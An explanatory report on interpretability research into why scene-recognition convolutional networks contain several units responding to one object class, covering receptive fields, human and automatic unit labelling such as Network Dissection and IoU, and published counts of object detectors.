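# Several units for one object class in scene-recognition convolutional networks

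## Scene-recognition networks and their units

A convolutional neural network trained only to recognize scenes, such as bedrooms and streets, also contains units that respond to particular objects, often several for the same kind of object. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) examined a network with six units that responded to lamps and nine that responded to people. They interpreted each unit as tuned to one type of lamp, or to people at a certain scale or doing a certain thing.

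Scene recognition, or scene classification, is the task of assigning a photograph to one of a fixed list of places. The survey *Deep Learning for Scene Classification* (Zeng, Liao and colleagues, 2021) defines a scene as a coherent view of a real environment, with a background and several objects arranged in it. During training, the network receives a photograph with a single label for the whole image, such as "bedroom", and an algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers to raise the score for that label. The label does not indicate whether the photograph contains a bed or where the bed is.

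A scene class is a category that the network learns to output, such as bedroom or ski resort. An object class is a kind of thing within the picture, such as a lamp or a person, and the scene networks get no labels for these. The same word can name both. In *Places*, the paper on the photograph collection behind most of these networks, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2016) point out that "elevator" refers to an object in ImageNet, a collection labelled mostly by the main object in each picture, while in Places it covers the elevator's door, interior or lobby, depending on where the observer stands. In the network that Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) studied in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, one late unit came to respond to airplanes, although "airplane" was not one of the labels. The scene classes included airfield, airport terminal, hangar, landing deck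 and runway, but photographs of these places do not always show an airplane.

### Filters, activation maps and pooling

A convolutional layer is a set of filters. Each filter is a small block of weights that the layer applies at every position of its input. Both of the 2014 networks share the design of AlexNet, a 2012 network with 96 filters in its first layer. Each of these filters covers 11×11 pixels and moves across the image four pixels at a time. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) compare such a filter to a family of cells in the visual cortex that all respond to a line at the same angle, each in its own part of the visual field.

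At each position the filter multiplies the values beneath it by its weights, adds up the products, and replaces a negative total with zero. For filter *k* at grid position (*i*, *j*):

$$a_k(i,j) = \max\Big(0,\; b_k + \sum_{c,u,v} w_k(c,u,v)\; x(c,\, s\,i+u,\, s\,j+v)\Big)$$

Here *x* is the input, *c* runs over its channels (red, green and blue in the first layer), *u* and *v* run over the filter's height and width, *s* is the step size, *w* holds the learned weights and *b* is a learned constant. In deeper layers the input is the stack of outputs from the layer below, so a filter there combines simpler patterns into more complex ones.

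From here on, a unit means one such filter, counted once no matter how many positions the layer applies it to. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) uses a broader definition, in which a unit can be any single number computed from the input. That definition also includes weighted combinations of filters, which this report calls directions.

A unit produces one number per position, so its output for a whole image is a grid, called its activation map. In conv5, AlexNet's fifth and last convolutional layer, the grid is 13×13. A high value in the upper left cell means that something in the upper left of the image fits the unit's weights well.

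Some of the layers are followed by max pooling, which keeps only the highest value in each small window of a map. AlexNet's pooling windows are three cells wide and move two cells at a time, so a 13×13 map shrinks to 6×6, but the number of units stays the same. "Pool5", the layer in which Zhou and colleagues counted their lamp and people units, consists of the last convolutional layer's 256 maps after pooling.

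Positions in these maps matter more for locating objects than for identifying them. Agrawal, Girshick and Malik (2014), in *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition*, took an AlexNet-type network trained on ImageNet and kept only the peak of each pooled fifth-layer map, discarding its position in the 6×6 grid. Mean average precision (out of 100) fell from 65.6 to 62.5 for identifying which objects an image contains, and from 47.6 to 25.4 for locating them. A unit's peak therefore holds most of the information useful for naming what is in a picture, which gives some support to the common practice of ranking images by that peak.

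### Why deeper units respond to larger things

A unit's receptive field at one position is the region of the image that can affect its output there. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2017) explains that each added layer extends this field by a fixed amount, and that each subsampling step multiplies the amount that later layers add.

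In AlexNet, receptive fields grow with each layer. A first-layer filter is 11 pixels wide, and neighbouring filter positions are 4 pixels apart, so a pooling window over three neighbours covers 11 + 2×4 = 19 pixels. After the second pooling step, the field is 67 pixels wide and neighbouring cells are 16 pixels apart, so each later filter or pooling window three cells wide adds 32 pixels. The field is therefore 99 pixels wide at the third layer, 131 at the fourth, 163 at the fifth, and 195 after the last pooling step. The input image is 227 pixels wide, so the theoretical receptive field of a pool5 unit covers most of it.

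In practice, a unit's output depends on a much smaller area of the image. Zhou and colleagues estimated the sizes in the last column by covering small patches of images one at a time and recording how much each unit's output changed.

| Layer of Places-CNN | Units | Activation map | Theoretical field (pixels across) | Measured field (pixels across) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pool1 | 96 | 27×27 | 19 | 17.8 ± 1.6 |
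| pool2 | 256 | 13×13 | 67 | 37.4 ± 5.9 |
| conv3 | 384 | 13×13 | 99 | 52.1 ± 10.6 |
| conv4 | 384 | 13×13 | 131 | 60.0 ± 13.7 |
| pool5 | 256 | 6×6 | 195 | 72.0 ± 20.0 |

Luo and colleagues later gave a reason for the gap. A pixel in the centre of the field can influence the output along many more paths through the intermediate layers than a pixel at the edge. In simplified networks, they proved that influence falls off from the centre roughly as a bell curve, whose width grows with the square root of the number of layers, while the theoretical field grows in proportion to the number of layers. They measured how much the output shifts for a tiny change in a pixel instead of covering patches, but both methods give a working region that is a fraction of the theoretical field.

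The receptive field of a pool5 unit is 72 ± 20 pixels wide, so it varies considerably between units but averages about a third of the image's width. That is a plausible size for a lamp or a person in a photograph of a room, but too small for the room itself, so pool5 units are reasonably well suited to responding to objects.

### One unit per object, or many

The final layer of a classifier has one output for each class, and the correct answer is a 1 for the right class and a 0 for every other class. Gale and colleagues call this a localist or "one-hot" code. The designers impose this code on the output layer, but the layers in between don't have to use it.

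In neuroscience, a localist code in the middle of a system is called a "grandmother cell", a hypothetical neuron that responds only to something very specific, such as one's grandmother's face. Agrawal and colleagues tested for such cells in networks, where a grandmother-cell filter for cats would fire strongly on all cats and on nothing else. In a distributed code, no single filter tells the classes apart, but a group of filters together does. They found a few grandmother-cell filters in their ImageNet network, for classes such as bicycle, person, car and cat. For most of the 20 object classes they tested, a classifier needed around 30 to 40 of the 256 filters to reach 90% of its full performance, though it needed only 15 for person and 100 for sofa.

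If Zhou and colleagues are right that each of the six lamp units detects its own type of lamp, the units fit neither description neatly. Each is far more specific than a unit in a fully distributed code, but none would fire on all lamps. Zhou and colleagues use "distributed code" at a higher level, for the relation between objects and scenes. Beds, lamps and walls each appear in several scene classes, so it takes a combination of objects to identify one scene.

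### Places-CNN and ImageNet-CNN

The 2014 study compared two networks with the same architecture, both trained from scratch. Places-CNN was trained on 2.4 million photographs in 205 scene classes and classified 50.0% of test images correctly. ImageNet-CNN was trained on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 object classes and reached 57.4%. Because the architecture was the same, differences between the networks' inner units should come from the training images and labels.

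The two accuracies measure different tasks, so they can't be used to rank the networks. The 50.0% figure also somewhat understates how well Places-CNN performs, because scene labels overlap. A photograph can show something between a field and a forest, and Zhou and colleagues warn in *Places* that scoring only the first guess may be an ill-defined measure for many scene classes. They report that an AlexNet trained on the same 205 classes had the correct label among its first five guesses 81.1% of the time. Features learned for objects can also be used to classify scenes, but less accurately. A linear classifier trained to name scenes from ImageNet-CNN's internal features scored 40.8% on the test images on which Places-CNN scored 50.0%.

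A rougher comparison shows the layers at which the two networks diverge. Zhou and colleagues ran about 200,000 images through both, half centred on an object and half showing scenes, and picked out the 100 images that produced the most total activation in each layer. At pool2 the mix was similar, with 55 object images for ImageNet-CNN and 47 for Places-CNN. The networks differed markedly from conv4 on, and at fc7, the last layer before the output, the counts were 78 and 24. A hundred images per layer is a small sample and total activation is a crude measure, but the pattern fits the usual view that early layers detect general-purpose edges and textures and later ones specialise in the training task.

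Both networks are historical systems. By October 2016 the best entry on the public leaderboard for the 205 scene classes had reached 64.1% accuracy. Most later work on scene units uses networks trained on Places365, a successor set with 1.8 million training photographs in 365 classes, and the recurring designs are VGG-16 and ResNet. VGG-16 has 13 convolutional layers. The version that Bau and colleagues analyzed has 512 units in its last convolutional layer, with 14×14 activation maps, and classifies 53.3% of photographs correctly. ResNet is a family of deeper networks with connections that skip over layers. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) compared both designs with AlexNet, and *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) still used an 18-layer ResNet trained on Places365 as a test case. Interpretability researchers still use these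 networks because they are small and well documented, and because many scene photographs come with object outlines that the units can be checked against.

### Objects as the parts of scenes

A network that recognises objects has no obvious set of parts to learn. People divide a face into functional, named parts such as the eyes, nose and mouth. Zhou and colleagues argue that because a face is so rigidly arranged, many other divisions would serve recognition equally well, and it is hard to predict which one a network will learn. Objects in a scene are arranged more loosely. A bed, a side table and a lamp can stand almost anywhere in a bedroom, and each keeps its own compact shape wherever it is placed, so a filter that responds to the object in any position is a natural result of training. A convolutional network is also flexible enough to learn to recognise scenes from overall texture or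 from unordered collections of small patches, as earlier systems did.

The researchers simplified the input to Places-CNN to find out what the network relied on. They divided a correctly classified photograph into segments and repeatedly removed the segment whose loss lowered the correct class's score least, until the network got the scene wrong. The remaining image contained approximately the minimum the network needed. An algorithm drew the segments in the first version. The second used the SUN database, a set of scene photographs in which people have outlined and named the objects, so that the researchers could count which objects remained.

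Beds remained in 87% of bedroom images, walls in 28% and windows in 21%. In art galleries, paintings remained in 81% of images and pictures in 58%. In bookstores, bookcases remained in 96%, books in 68% and shelves in 67%. The pattern was less clear in amusement parks, where carousels remained in 75% of images, rides in 64% and roller coasters in 50%.

These differences are large, and the contrast between beds and walls is the most informative, since walls often fill more of a bedroom photograph than the bed does. However, removing the least useful segment at each step finds one sufficient remnant and may miss others. A more serious limit is that the experiment cannot distinguish a network that responds to beds from one that responds to the texture of bedspreads, because the bedspread stays in the picture as long as the bed does. The experiment establishes that the regions occupied by certain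 objects carry much of the evidence for the scene class, but it does so only by changing the image and recording the output, without examining the network's internal activity.

The 2014 paper examines the 256 units in the network's pool5 layer to determine whether those objects have units of their own. It looks at which object classes appear there and whether each maps to one unit or several.

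## How a unit's preferred images are found and named

It is hard to tell what a pool5 unit responds to from its weights alone, because they multiply the outputs of the layer below, not pixels. Researchers therefore run a large collection of photographs through the network and look at those that produce the unit's highest outputs, called its top-activating images. For each unit, Zhou and colleagues ranked about 200,000 scene and object photographs by the unit's output.

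Top-*k* lists are still a common starting point. *DUNE* (2026), a method for separating the different things a single unit may respond to, starts with a list that ranks positions within images instead of whole images, so one photograph can supply several entries. A larger *k* adds weaker responses and possibly more kinds of content.

### Locating the active region

A top-ranked photograph usually contains more than one object. If it shows a bedroom with a lamp, the ranking doesn't show whether the unit responds to the lamp, the bedside table or the wall behind them. Zhou and colleagues determined this by covering parts of the picture.

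They made many copies of each top image and covered a different spot in each copy with a random patch of 11×11 pixels. Neighbouring patch positions were 3 pixels apart. An image 227 pixels wide therefore has 73 positions in each direction, or 5,329 in total, which is consistent with the paper's figure of about 5,000 copies per image. They ran every copy through the network and recorded how much the unit's output changed from its value on the original. These changes, arranged by patch position, form a discrepancy map. Its values are large where the patch hid something the unit's output depended on, and close to zero elsewhere.

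A single map describes one photograph. To get a property of the unit, the researchers shifted each map so that the position of the unit's peak output lay at the centre, and then averaged the maps. If Δᵢ(*p*) is the change recorded when the patch covers position *p* of the *i*-th top image, and *cᵢ* is the position of the peak in that image, the average at a displacement *d* from the centre is

$$R(d) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \Delta_i(c_i + d)$$

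Without the shift, a lamp on the left of one photograph and a lamp on the right of another would average into a blur across most of the frame. The area where *R* is large is the unit's empirical receptive field, listed in the earlier table as the measured field. It averages 72 pixels across for pool5 units.

The same procedure gave almost the same sizes for ImageNet-CNN. The size was 70.3 pixels at pool5, and at every earlier layer the two networks differed by about one pixel or less. The region's size therefore seems to depend mostly on the architecture, while the training images determine what the unit responds to within it.

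The method yields one field per unit, which Zhou and colleagues treat as a square, so a unit that responds to both close-up faces and distant crowds would get an average that fits neither. The method also hides only one small patch at a time. If either the shade or the base of a lamp can activate a unit on its own, hiding one changes little, and the map will understate how much both matter.

The researchers then used the unit's receptive field to cut out the active region of each top image. They kept the positions where the unit's output exceeded a threshold and marked the part of the photograph that the receptive field covers at those positions. The segmented image shows the lamp that the unit responded to, but not the rest of the bedroom.

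### Labels written by people

Zhou and colleagues showed these segmented images to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. For each unit, a worker saw the top 60 and did three things:

- name the theme that the images have in common, in the worker's own words;
- mark the images that do not fit the theme;
- assign the theme to one of six levels.

The levels run from simple elements and colours (such as "blue" or "horizontal lines") through materials and textures ("wood"), regions and surfaces ("road"), object parts ("leg") and objects ("car") to whole scenes ("kitchen"). The researchers didn't give the workers a list of terms, which might have biased the answers or hidden interesting properties. To check that workers were paying attention, they mixed in three images that gave the unit a strongly negative output, and a worker could submit the task only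 after marking all three as misfits.

Top-image precision is the share of a unit's top-activating images that fit the label. If a worker writes "lamp" and marks 12 of the 60 images as misfits, the precision is 48/60, or 80%. When counting the units at each level, Zhou and colleagues included only those with a precision above 75%, or more than 45 of the 60 images. Around 60% of the units in each layer met this threshold. Among these, units in pool1 and pool2 mostly had labels for colours and simple elements, while object and scene labels became more frequent in conv4 and pool5. This shift was stronger in Places-CNN than in ImageNet-CNN.

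Precision depends on the label's wording as well as on the unit, because the same worker chooses the theme and then judges the images against it. Suppose that 40 of the 60 images show desk lamps, 15 show ceiling lamps and 5 show something else. A worker who writes "desk lamp" gives the unit a precision of 67%, which is below the cut-off, while one who writes "lamp" gives it 92%. The measure therefore favours broad labels, and a high value is weak evidence for any finer description of what the unit responds to. It also covers only 60 of the 200,000 images, so it leaves out any lamps further down the ranking.

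Free wording also makes units harder to count, because one worker may write "lamp" and another "table lamp" for much the same images. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) describe how they reduced the 2014 answers to one description per unit. Three raters had each written a short phrase and given a confidence score. The researchers used the most common phrase where raters agreed and the one with the highest confidence where they did not. To count the units for each object class, Zhou and colleagues had also matched the workers' tags by hand to object names in the SUN database, so the count of six lamp units depends partly on decisions about which phrases mean "lamp".

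### Network Dissection

Human labelling becomes expensive for networks with many wide layers. Network Dissection, which Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017, replaces the human labellers with a calculation. It treats each unit's active regions as an outline of one concept and measures how well they match outlines that people have already drawn.

The outlines come from Broden, a dataset that Bau and colleagues assembled from five existing collections. It covers scenes, objects, object parts, materials, textures and colours. People outlined most of the examples pixel by pixel, but scene and texture labels apply to whole images. An algorithm assigned every pixel one of eleven colour names. A pixel can have several labels, so one on the leg of a black cat is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black".

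The researchers merged synonyms, ignored positional words such as "left", and dropped any label with fewer than 10 example images. Zhou, Bau and colleagues counted 1,197 concepts in total. Their counts for the six categories add up to 1,376, presumably because some words belong to more than one category.

The calculation has five steps:

1. Run every Broden image through the network and collect the unit's activation maps.
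2. Find the threshold *T* that the unit's output exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in all images. Each unit gets its own threshold, so a unit with generally large outputs has no advantage.
3. Enlarge each activation map to the size of the outlines, filling in the values between grid points by interpolation.
4. Mark every pixel where the enlarged map reaches *T*. This is the unit's active region.
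5. Compare the active region with the outline of each concept.

The comparison uses intersection over union, or IoU. With *M_k*(*x*) as the active region of unit *k* in image *x*, and *L_c*(*x*) as the area labelled with concept *c*,

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

The vertical bars stand for the number of pixels in an area. The sums include only images with at least one label of the same category as *c*, because some source collections have, for example, texture labels but no object labels.

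An invented example with three photographs shows how the score behaves.

| Photograph | Lamp pixels | Active pixels | Pixels in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, with a desk lamp | 300 | 200 | 150 |
| B, with a desk lamp | 500 | 300 | 150 |
| C, with a ceiling lamp | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 500 | 300 |

The intersection is 300 pixels. The union is 1,000 + 500 − 300 = 1,200, since the overlap counts only once. The IoU for "lamp" is 300/1,200 = 0.25. Photograph C lowers the score even though the unit is inactive there, because the photograph's 200 lamp pixels enlarge the union. Unlike top-image precision, IoU falls when the unit misses lamps. If tables cover 2,400 pixels of the same photographs, and 100 of the active pixels lie on them, the IoU for "table" is 100/2,800, or about 0.04.

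Bau and colleagues count a unit as a detector for a concept if the IoU exceeds 0.04. If several concepts pass, the unit is labelled with the highest-scoring one. In the example, "lamp" has by far the highest score, and "table" (0.036 before rounding) falls below the cut-off. The number of unique detectors in a layer is the number of different concepts assigned to its units, so six lamp units would add one to the count. Changing the cut-off changes how many units count as detectors, but Bau and colleagues found that it did not change the ranking of networks.

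The 0.5% threshold limits how high a unit can score on large objects, so a cut-off of 0.04 is less lenient for them than it seems. Suppose that buildings cover 10% of all pixels in the collection. Even if every active pixel of a unit fell on a building, the intersection would be roughly 0.5% of all pixels and the union 10%, for an IoU of 0.05. A lamp unit does not face this limit if lamps cover about as much area as the unit's active region. Scores for large and small objects are therefore hard to compare, and a building unit that barely passes may be close to the highest score the 0.5% threshold allows.

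#### Changes in the 2020 version

In their 2020 study of the VGG-16 scene network, Bau and colleagues used a segmentation network, which labels every pixel, to draw the outlines in held-out photographs from Places365, instead of relying on human outlines as before. The segmentation network had learned from scenes that people had labelled. The researchers scored each unit against 1,825 concepts, raised the share of active positions from 0.5% to 1%, and kept the cut-off at 4%.

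Labelling images with a segmentation network makes it possible to test units on any collection of images, including the kind of photograph the scene network was trained on, but it adds a source of error. The segmentation network's mean IoU was 23.4% for objects, 28.8% for parts and 54.2% for materials. A unit that responds correctly to a lamp gets a lower score if the segmentation network misses the lamp. The larger active region also raises the highest possible score, which doubles to 0.10 in the building example. IoU scores from 2020 and 2017 therefore aren't directly comparable. For scale, the airplane unit in the VGG-16 network scored 0.09.

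#### How well the automatic labels fit

Bau and colleagues asked Mechanical Turk raters to judge the 2017 labels for Places-AlexNet, an AlexNet trained on the 205 scene classes. A rater saw a word or phrase and 15 top images with the active regions highlighted, then answered yes or no when asked if the word or phrase described most of the highlighted patches. Zhou, Bau and colleagues add that the raters saw human and automatic labels in random order and did not know which was which.

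The comparison covered only units for which raters had already approved a human description. In the last convolutional layer, 194 of the 256 units qualified. The table gives the share of labels that raters accepted for these units, sorted by type.

| Type of unit | Units | Human labels accepted | Automatic labels accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 12 | 100% | 67% |
| Texture | 23 | 96% | 39% |
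| Material | 8 | 100% | 75% |
| Object part | 16 | 88% | 75% |
| Object | 114 | 90% | 75% |
| Scene | 21 | 81% | 86% |
| All | 194 | 91% | 71% |

For objects, the raters rejected about one in four automatic labels and one in ten human labels. The selection of units favours the human labels, since it excludes units that only Network Dissection could name. The raters also saw only the top images, while IoU measures how well a label fits over the whole dataset. Some of the rejected labels may therefore describe a unit's weaker responses well but its strongest ones badly. The gap was much wider in the first layer, where the raters accepted 82% of human labels and 37% of automatic ones.

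People and Network Dissection sometimes label a unit differently when both labels are reasonable. For one conv4 unit, people wrote "horizontal lines" and Network Dissection's label was "crosswalk". For another, people wrote "windows" and the program's label was the texture "chequered". A crosswalk is a set of parallel lines, and a wall of windows is a chequered surface, so both labels may fit a unit's top images equally well but lead to different predictions about which new images will activate it.

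### How the word list affects the label

Network Dissection can only name a unit after a concept labeled in its dataset, Broden. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a unit matching a concept Broden lacks scores badly, however consistent its responses are. For studying several units that share an object class, overly coarse labels are at least as much of a problem as missing ones.

The invented lamp example illustrates this if we add a second unit to the one that responds to desk lamps. The second unit also has 500 active pixels, 180 of them on the ceiling lamp in photograph C. The scores depend on whether the list contains only "lamp" or also the two subtypes.

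| Unit | IoU for "lamp" | IoU for "desk lamp" | IoU for "ceiling lamp" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active on desk lamps | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Active on the ceiling lamp | 0.14 | 0 | 0.35 |

With the coarse list, both units get the name "lamp", so the results show two units for one class. With the finer list, the same units, tested on the same photographs, get different names and count as two unique detectors. The coarse list also gives the ceiling-lamp unit a lower score, 0.14 instead of 0.35, because every desk lamp counts as a miss. Units that share a label may therefore be near-duplicates or represent separate subtypes, and the label alone can't distinguish the two.

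In *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) provide evidence of this effect in a real scene network. They examined 512 units in the last convolutional layer of an 18-layer ResNet trained on Places365. Their method uses a segmentation model that outlines the parts of an image matching any list of words the user enters. A unit's label can combine up to three concepts with AND, OR and AND NOT, as in "(cat OR dog) AND brown", and the program searches for the combination with the highest IoU. They also divided each unit's outputs into five ranges from weak to strong and found a separate label for each.

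Outlines from the segmentation model and human outlines of the same photographs gave similar results. For the strongest responses, the average IoU was 0.079 with the model's outlines and 0.070 with the human ones. A hundred people rated how well the labels matched the active regions, and both sets scored 3.53 out of 5. They rated the model-based labels somewhat higher for being at the right level of detail (3.19 against 2.98).

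The labels were less similar. The two versions used the same word list but shared only 56% of their concepts for the strongest responses. One unit was labeled "cdplayer" with the human outlines and "videoplayer" with the model's, so it probably responds to a box of electronics that either word would fit. Another unit seemed to respond to shop windows, but the list had no entry for them. Its best label combined "trade name", "brand name" and similar terms, with an IoU of 0.093. When La Rosa and Gilpin added the missing concepts, the new terms entered the label and its IoU rose.

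A word added to the list appears in the unit's label only if it improves the match. But someone has to notice that the word is missing, and in this case the researchers noticed by looking at the images. The list is best understood as a set of hypotheses about the unit, and the winning label as the best of those included.

### Free text and several labels per unit

Methods from 2025 and 2026 try to remove the need for a fixed list of labels by having a language model propose them. In *LINE*, Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026) built an iterative method of this kind and tested it on networks including two scene-recognition ResNets, with 18 and 50 layers, trained on Places365.

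The loop starts with a scoreboard of ten ImageNet class names, five that activate the unit most strongly and five chosen at random. A language model proposes a new label from this scoreboard. If "strawberry" and "cherry" score well, it may propose "red fruit". An image generator then generates five images of the proposed concept, and the unit's average output on them becomes the label's score. After ten rounds, the language model also proposes a summary of the three best labels, and the loop selects the label with the highest score. For one unit, the starting list included "pool table" and "dumbbell", and the loop arrived at "weightlifting", which activated the unit more strongly than either.

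Zaigrajew and colleagues scored the labels by AUC, the probability that a unit responds more strongly to a picture generated from its label than to an ordinary control image. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Averaged over 100 units, *LINE* scored 0.93 and 0.94 on the two scene networks. CLIP-Dissect, which picks labels from a fixed list using a model that matches images to text, scored 0.89 on both. Across all the networks in the study, the language model supplied the winning label for about a quarter of the units, and the rest kept a name from the initial vocabulary.

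*LINE*'s advantage depends partly on the test. *LINE* and the benchmark use the same image generator, and *LINE*'s AUC fell with a different generator, though it stayed ahead. Another test uses no generated images and instead correlates the unit's output on real photographs with how well each photograph fits the label. On that test DnD, a rival free-text method, did better than *LINE* on both scene networks.

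The loop also searches for the single label that produces the highest average output. In principle this helps with subtypes, since the program could find "paper lantern" when the starting list contains only "lamp". It works less well for a unit that responds to several different things, because the search may find one of them and miss the others, as Zaigrajew and colleagues note.

In *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) address that problem by grouping the images before naming them. They crop each of a unit's top 20 images to the region where the unit is most active, then cluster the crops by visual similarity. The program chooses the number of clusters to suit the data. Each cluster gets its own labels, though these again come from a fixed list. The researchers then use an image generator to make images for every label and record how often these images strongly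 activate the unit.

On a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet, labels from this method passed the check about 86% of the time, against 58% for CLIP-Dissect and 45% for Network Dissection. Some of that lead probably comes from the method using the same check to discard labels that fail. The check is still useful. For one unit, the crops had suggested both "curly dense coat" and "small round beards". Pictures of curly dense coats activated the unit 98% of the time and pictures of small round beards only 26%, so the beards most likely just happened to appear in the highest-ranking photographs.

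*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues, 2025) clusters a unit's top examples and describes each cluster in free text, but the units are in language models and the examples are text passages. The method collects 1,000 passages from the top 1% of a unit's responses, sorts them into five clusters, and has a large language model describe the 20 strongest passages in each, which gives five descriptions per unit.

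On the language model GPT-2 XL, the best of the five descriptions had an average AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.64 for an earlier method that writes one description per unit. But picking the best of five inflates the score. When Kopf and colleagues gave units descriptions that belonged to other units, the best of five still reached 0.65. The units' own five descriptions also averaged 0.65, so a typical one is about as accurate as a description from the earlier method. The gain comes from having at least one description that fits the unit well.

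The number of clusters is fixed at five, so a unit with a single theme gets five similar descriptions. Kopf and colleagues measure how varied a unit's responses are by calculating how similar its five descriptions are in meaning. For one unit, the descriptions of nearly every cluster involved units of time. A human annotator who read the same passages without seeing the program's answers wrote "time measurements" for most of the clusters.

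## How many units each object class gets, and why

Zhou and colleagues used the workers' labels in 2014 to count the object detectors in pool5 of Places-CNN, and found that 141 of the 256 units detect objects. Fifteen respond to buildings, nine to people and six to lamps, so these three classes account for about a fifth of the object units. The other 115 units do not detect objects. Zhou and colleagues suggest that learning may have been incomplete, or that the network may also describe scenes by textures and parts of objects.

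ImageNet-CNN has 15 units for dogs in the same layer and several more for parts of dogs, such as bodies and legs. That is less surprising, because about 120 of its 1,000 classes are dog breeds, and distinguishing them requires features that differ between breeds. Places-CNN's labels did not require it to distinguish one lamp from another, so its six lamp units need another explanation.

The count of 141 depends on the method. For such a network, 114 of the human descriptions that raters later approved were for objects. Network Dissection, which requires an IoU above 0.04, finds 81 object units in an AlexNet trained on Places photographs. The counts below can therefore be compared only when they come from the same method.

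### Total and unique detectors

Zhou, Bau and Torralba's *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations* reports the number of units in each network's last convolutional layer whose best label is an object class, and the number of unique detectors among them. The last column below is the first number divided by the second.

| Network | Training images | Units in the layer | Total object detectors | Unique object detectors | Units per class |
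|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 256 | 49 | 21 | 2.3 |
| AlexNet | Places | 256 | 81 | 40 | 2.0 |
| ResNet | ImageNet | 2,048 | 858 | 75 | 11.4 |
| ResNet | Places | 2,048 | 774 | 84 | 9.2 |

The ResNet layer has eight times as many units as the AlexNet layer. When both networks are trained on Places, the ResNet layer has almost ten times as many object detectors, but they cover only about twice as many classes. Most of the additional detectors share a label with another unit.

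Counting all object detectors instead of only unique ones can reverse a comparison between networks. The ResNet trained on ImageNet has more object detectors in total than the one trained on Places, but fewer unique ones. Zhou, Bau and Torralba write that scene training produces more object detectors when the architecture stays the same, but for ResNet this is true only of unique detectors.

The averages also hide large differences between classes. The class with the most units is dog in both ImageNet networks, water in the Places AlexNet and airplane in the Places ResNet. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023), which argues that single units do not represent concepts, reports that up to 37 ResNet units are linked to "airplane". The text of the Network Dissection papers confirms that airplane comes first but gives no number, so the 37 probably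 comes from a bar chart and may be slightly off. Freiesleben also writes that only a small fraction of ResNet's units reach an IoU of 4% with any concept. This seems to conflict with the table, where 774 of 2,048 units (38%) pass for objects alone.

Bau and colleagues reported in 2020 that the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 network trained on Places365 matched 51 object classes, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Several concepts, including "airplane" and "head", had more than one unit. The 51 does not belong in the table above, because scores from the 2020 and 2017 versions of the method are not comparable. The 2020 version also has many more names for parts, because it splits each object class into top, bottom, left and right halves and treats each half as a separate concept. A unit that responds mostly to the upper half of buildings may therefore no longer count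 towards "building" and may instead add a new name to the list of unique detectors.

#### What the cut-off does to the counts

Raising the IoU cut-off lowers both numbers, but usually at different rates. The project page by Bau and colleagues shows two selected units per class for several networks, and four of the VGG-16 classes illustrate the effect.

| Class | IoU of the two units | Counted at 0.04 | Counted at 0.10 |
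|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.205 and 0.112 | 2 | 2 |
| Airplane | 0.150 and 0.077 | 2 | 1 |
| Train | 0.126 and 0.058 | 2 | 1 |
| House | 0.070 and 0.070 | 2 | 0 |
| All four | | 8 total, 4 unique | 4 total, 3 unique |

The stricter cut-off halves the total number of units but removes only one class, because a class stays if at least one of its units passes. The average number of units per class falls from 2 to 1.3. The choice of cut-off therefore affects whether a class has several units more than whether it has any.

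Even a low cut-off can miss the most specialised units. Zhou, Bau and colleagues point out that a unit for something as narrow as the leg of a wooden stool would have a low IoU for "chair", so the count might leave it out.

#### More units, but not better ones

In a 152-layer ResNet, Zhou, Bau and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.08) between the number of units for an object class and the average IoU of those units. One might expect a stronger correlation if the network put more of its capacity into some classes than others, because those classes might then have better units as well as more of them.

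The paper describes this as weakly positive, which seems too strong. A correlation of 0.08 accounts for less than 1% of the variation, and with 84 classes its standard error is about 0.11, so it is indistinguishable from zero.

If units divided each class cleanly into subtypes, we would tend to see a negative correlation. A unit that covers only a fifth of the area that lamps occupy can't have an IoU above 0.2 for "lamp", so more and narrower units should mean lower scores. But the cut-off hides some of this effect by removing the narrowest units before the scores are averaged.

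### Objects that tell scenes apart

Zhou and colleagues argued in 2014 that training produces units for the objects most useful for telling scenes apart. They compared this with the simpler possibility that units go to the objects that appear most often.

Both comparisons used 8,220 annotated photographs from the SUN database. The photographs come from the same 205 scene classes as the Places-CNN training set but share no images with it. The researchers first counted how often each object class occurs. The counts follow Zipf's law, meaning a few classes are very common and most are rare. The correlation between an object class's frequency and its number of pool5 units was 0.54.

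The usefulness of an object class was measured by how well it predicts the scene, using the human annotations and not the network. The number of units for each object class had a correlation of 0.84 with the number of scene classes for which that object class was the most informative.

A less common object can be more useful for recognizing a scene. Suppose a dataset has ten scene classes, six of them indoor, with ten photographs each. Walls appear in all 60 indoor photographs, while beds appear in only ten photographs, nine of which are bedrooms. Guessing "bedroom" would be right for nine of the ten photographs with a bed, but for only ten of the 60 with a wall.

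In separate linear fits, usefulness accounts for about 71% of the variation in unit counts and frequency for about 29%, based on the squared correlations. This is good evidence that usefulness matters, but the two measures probably overlap, and Zhou and colleagues do not report how strongly the measures correlate with each other. Unit counts are also very uneven, so a few classes such as building could account for much of the result. Finally, the measure of usefulness ignores scenes for which an object is the second-best clue, even if there are dozens of them.

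#### Why this does not explain subtypes

The correlation is across object classes, so it can help explain why building has 15 units and another class has one, but it would be just as high if all 15 building units were copies of each other.

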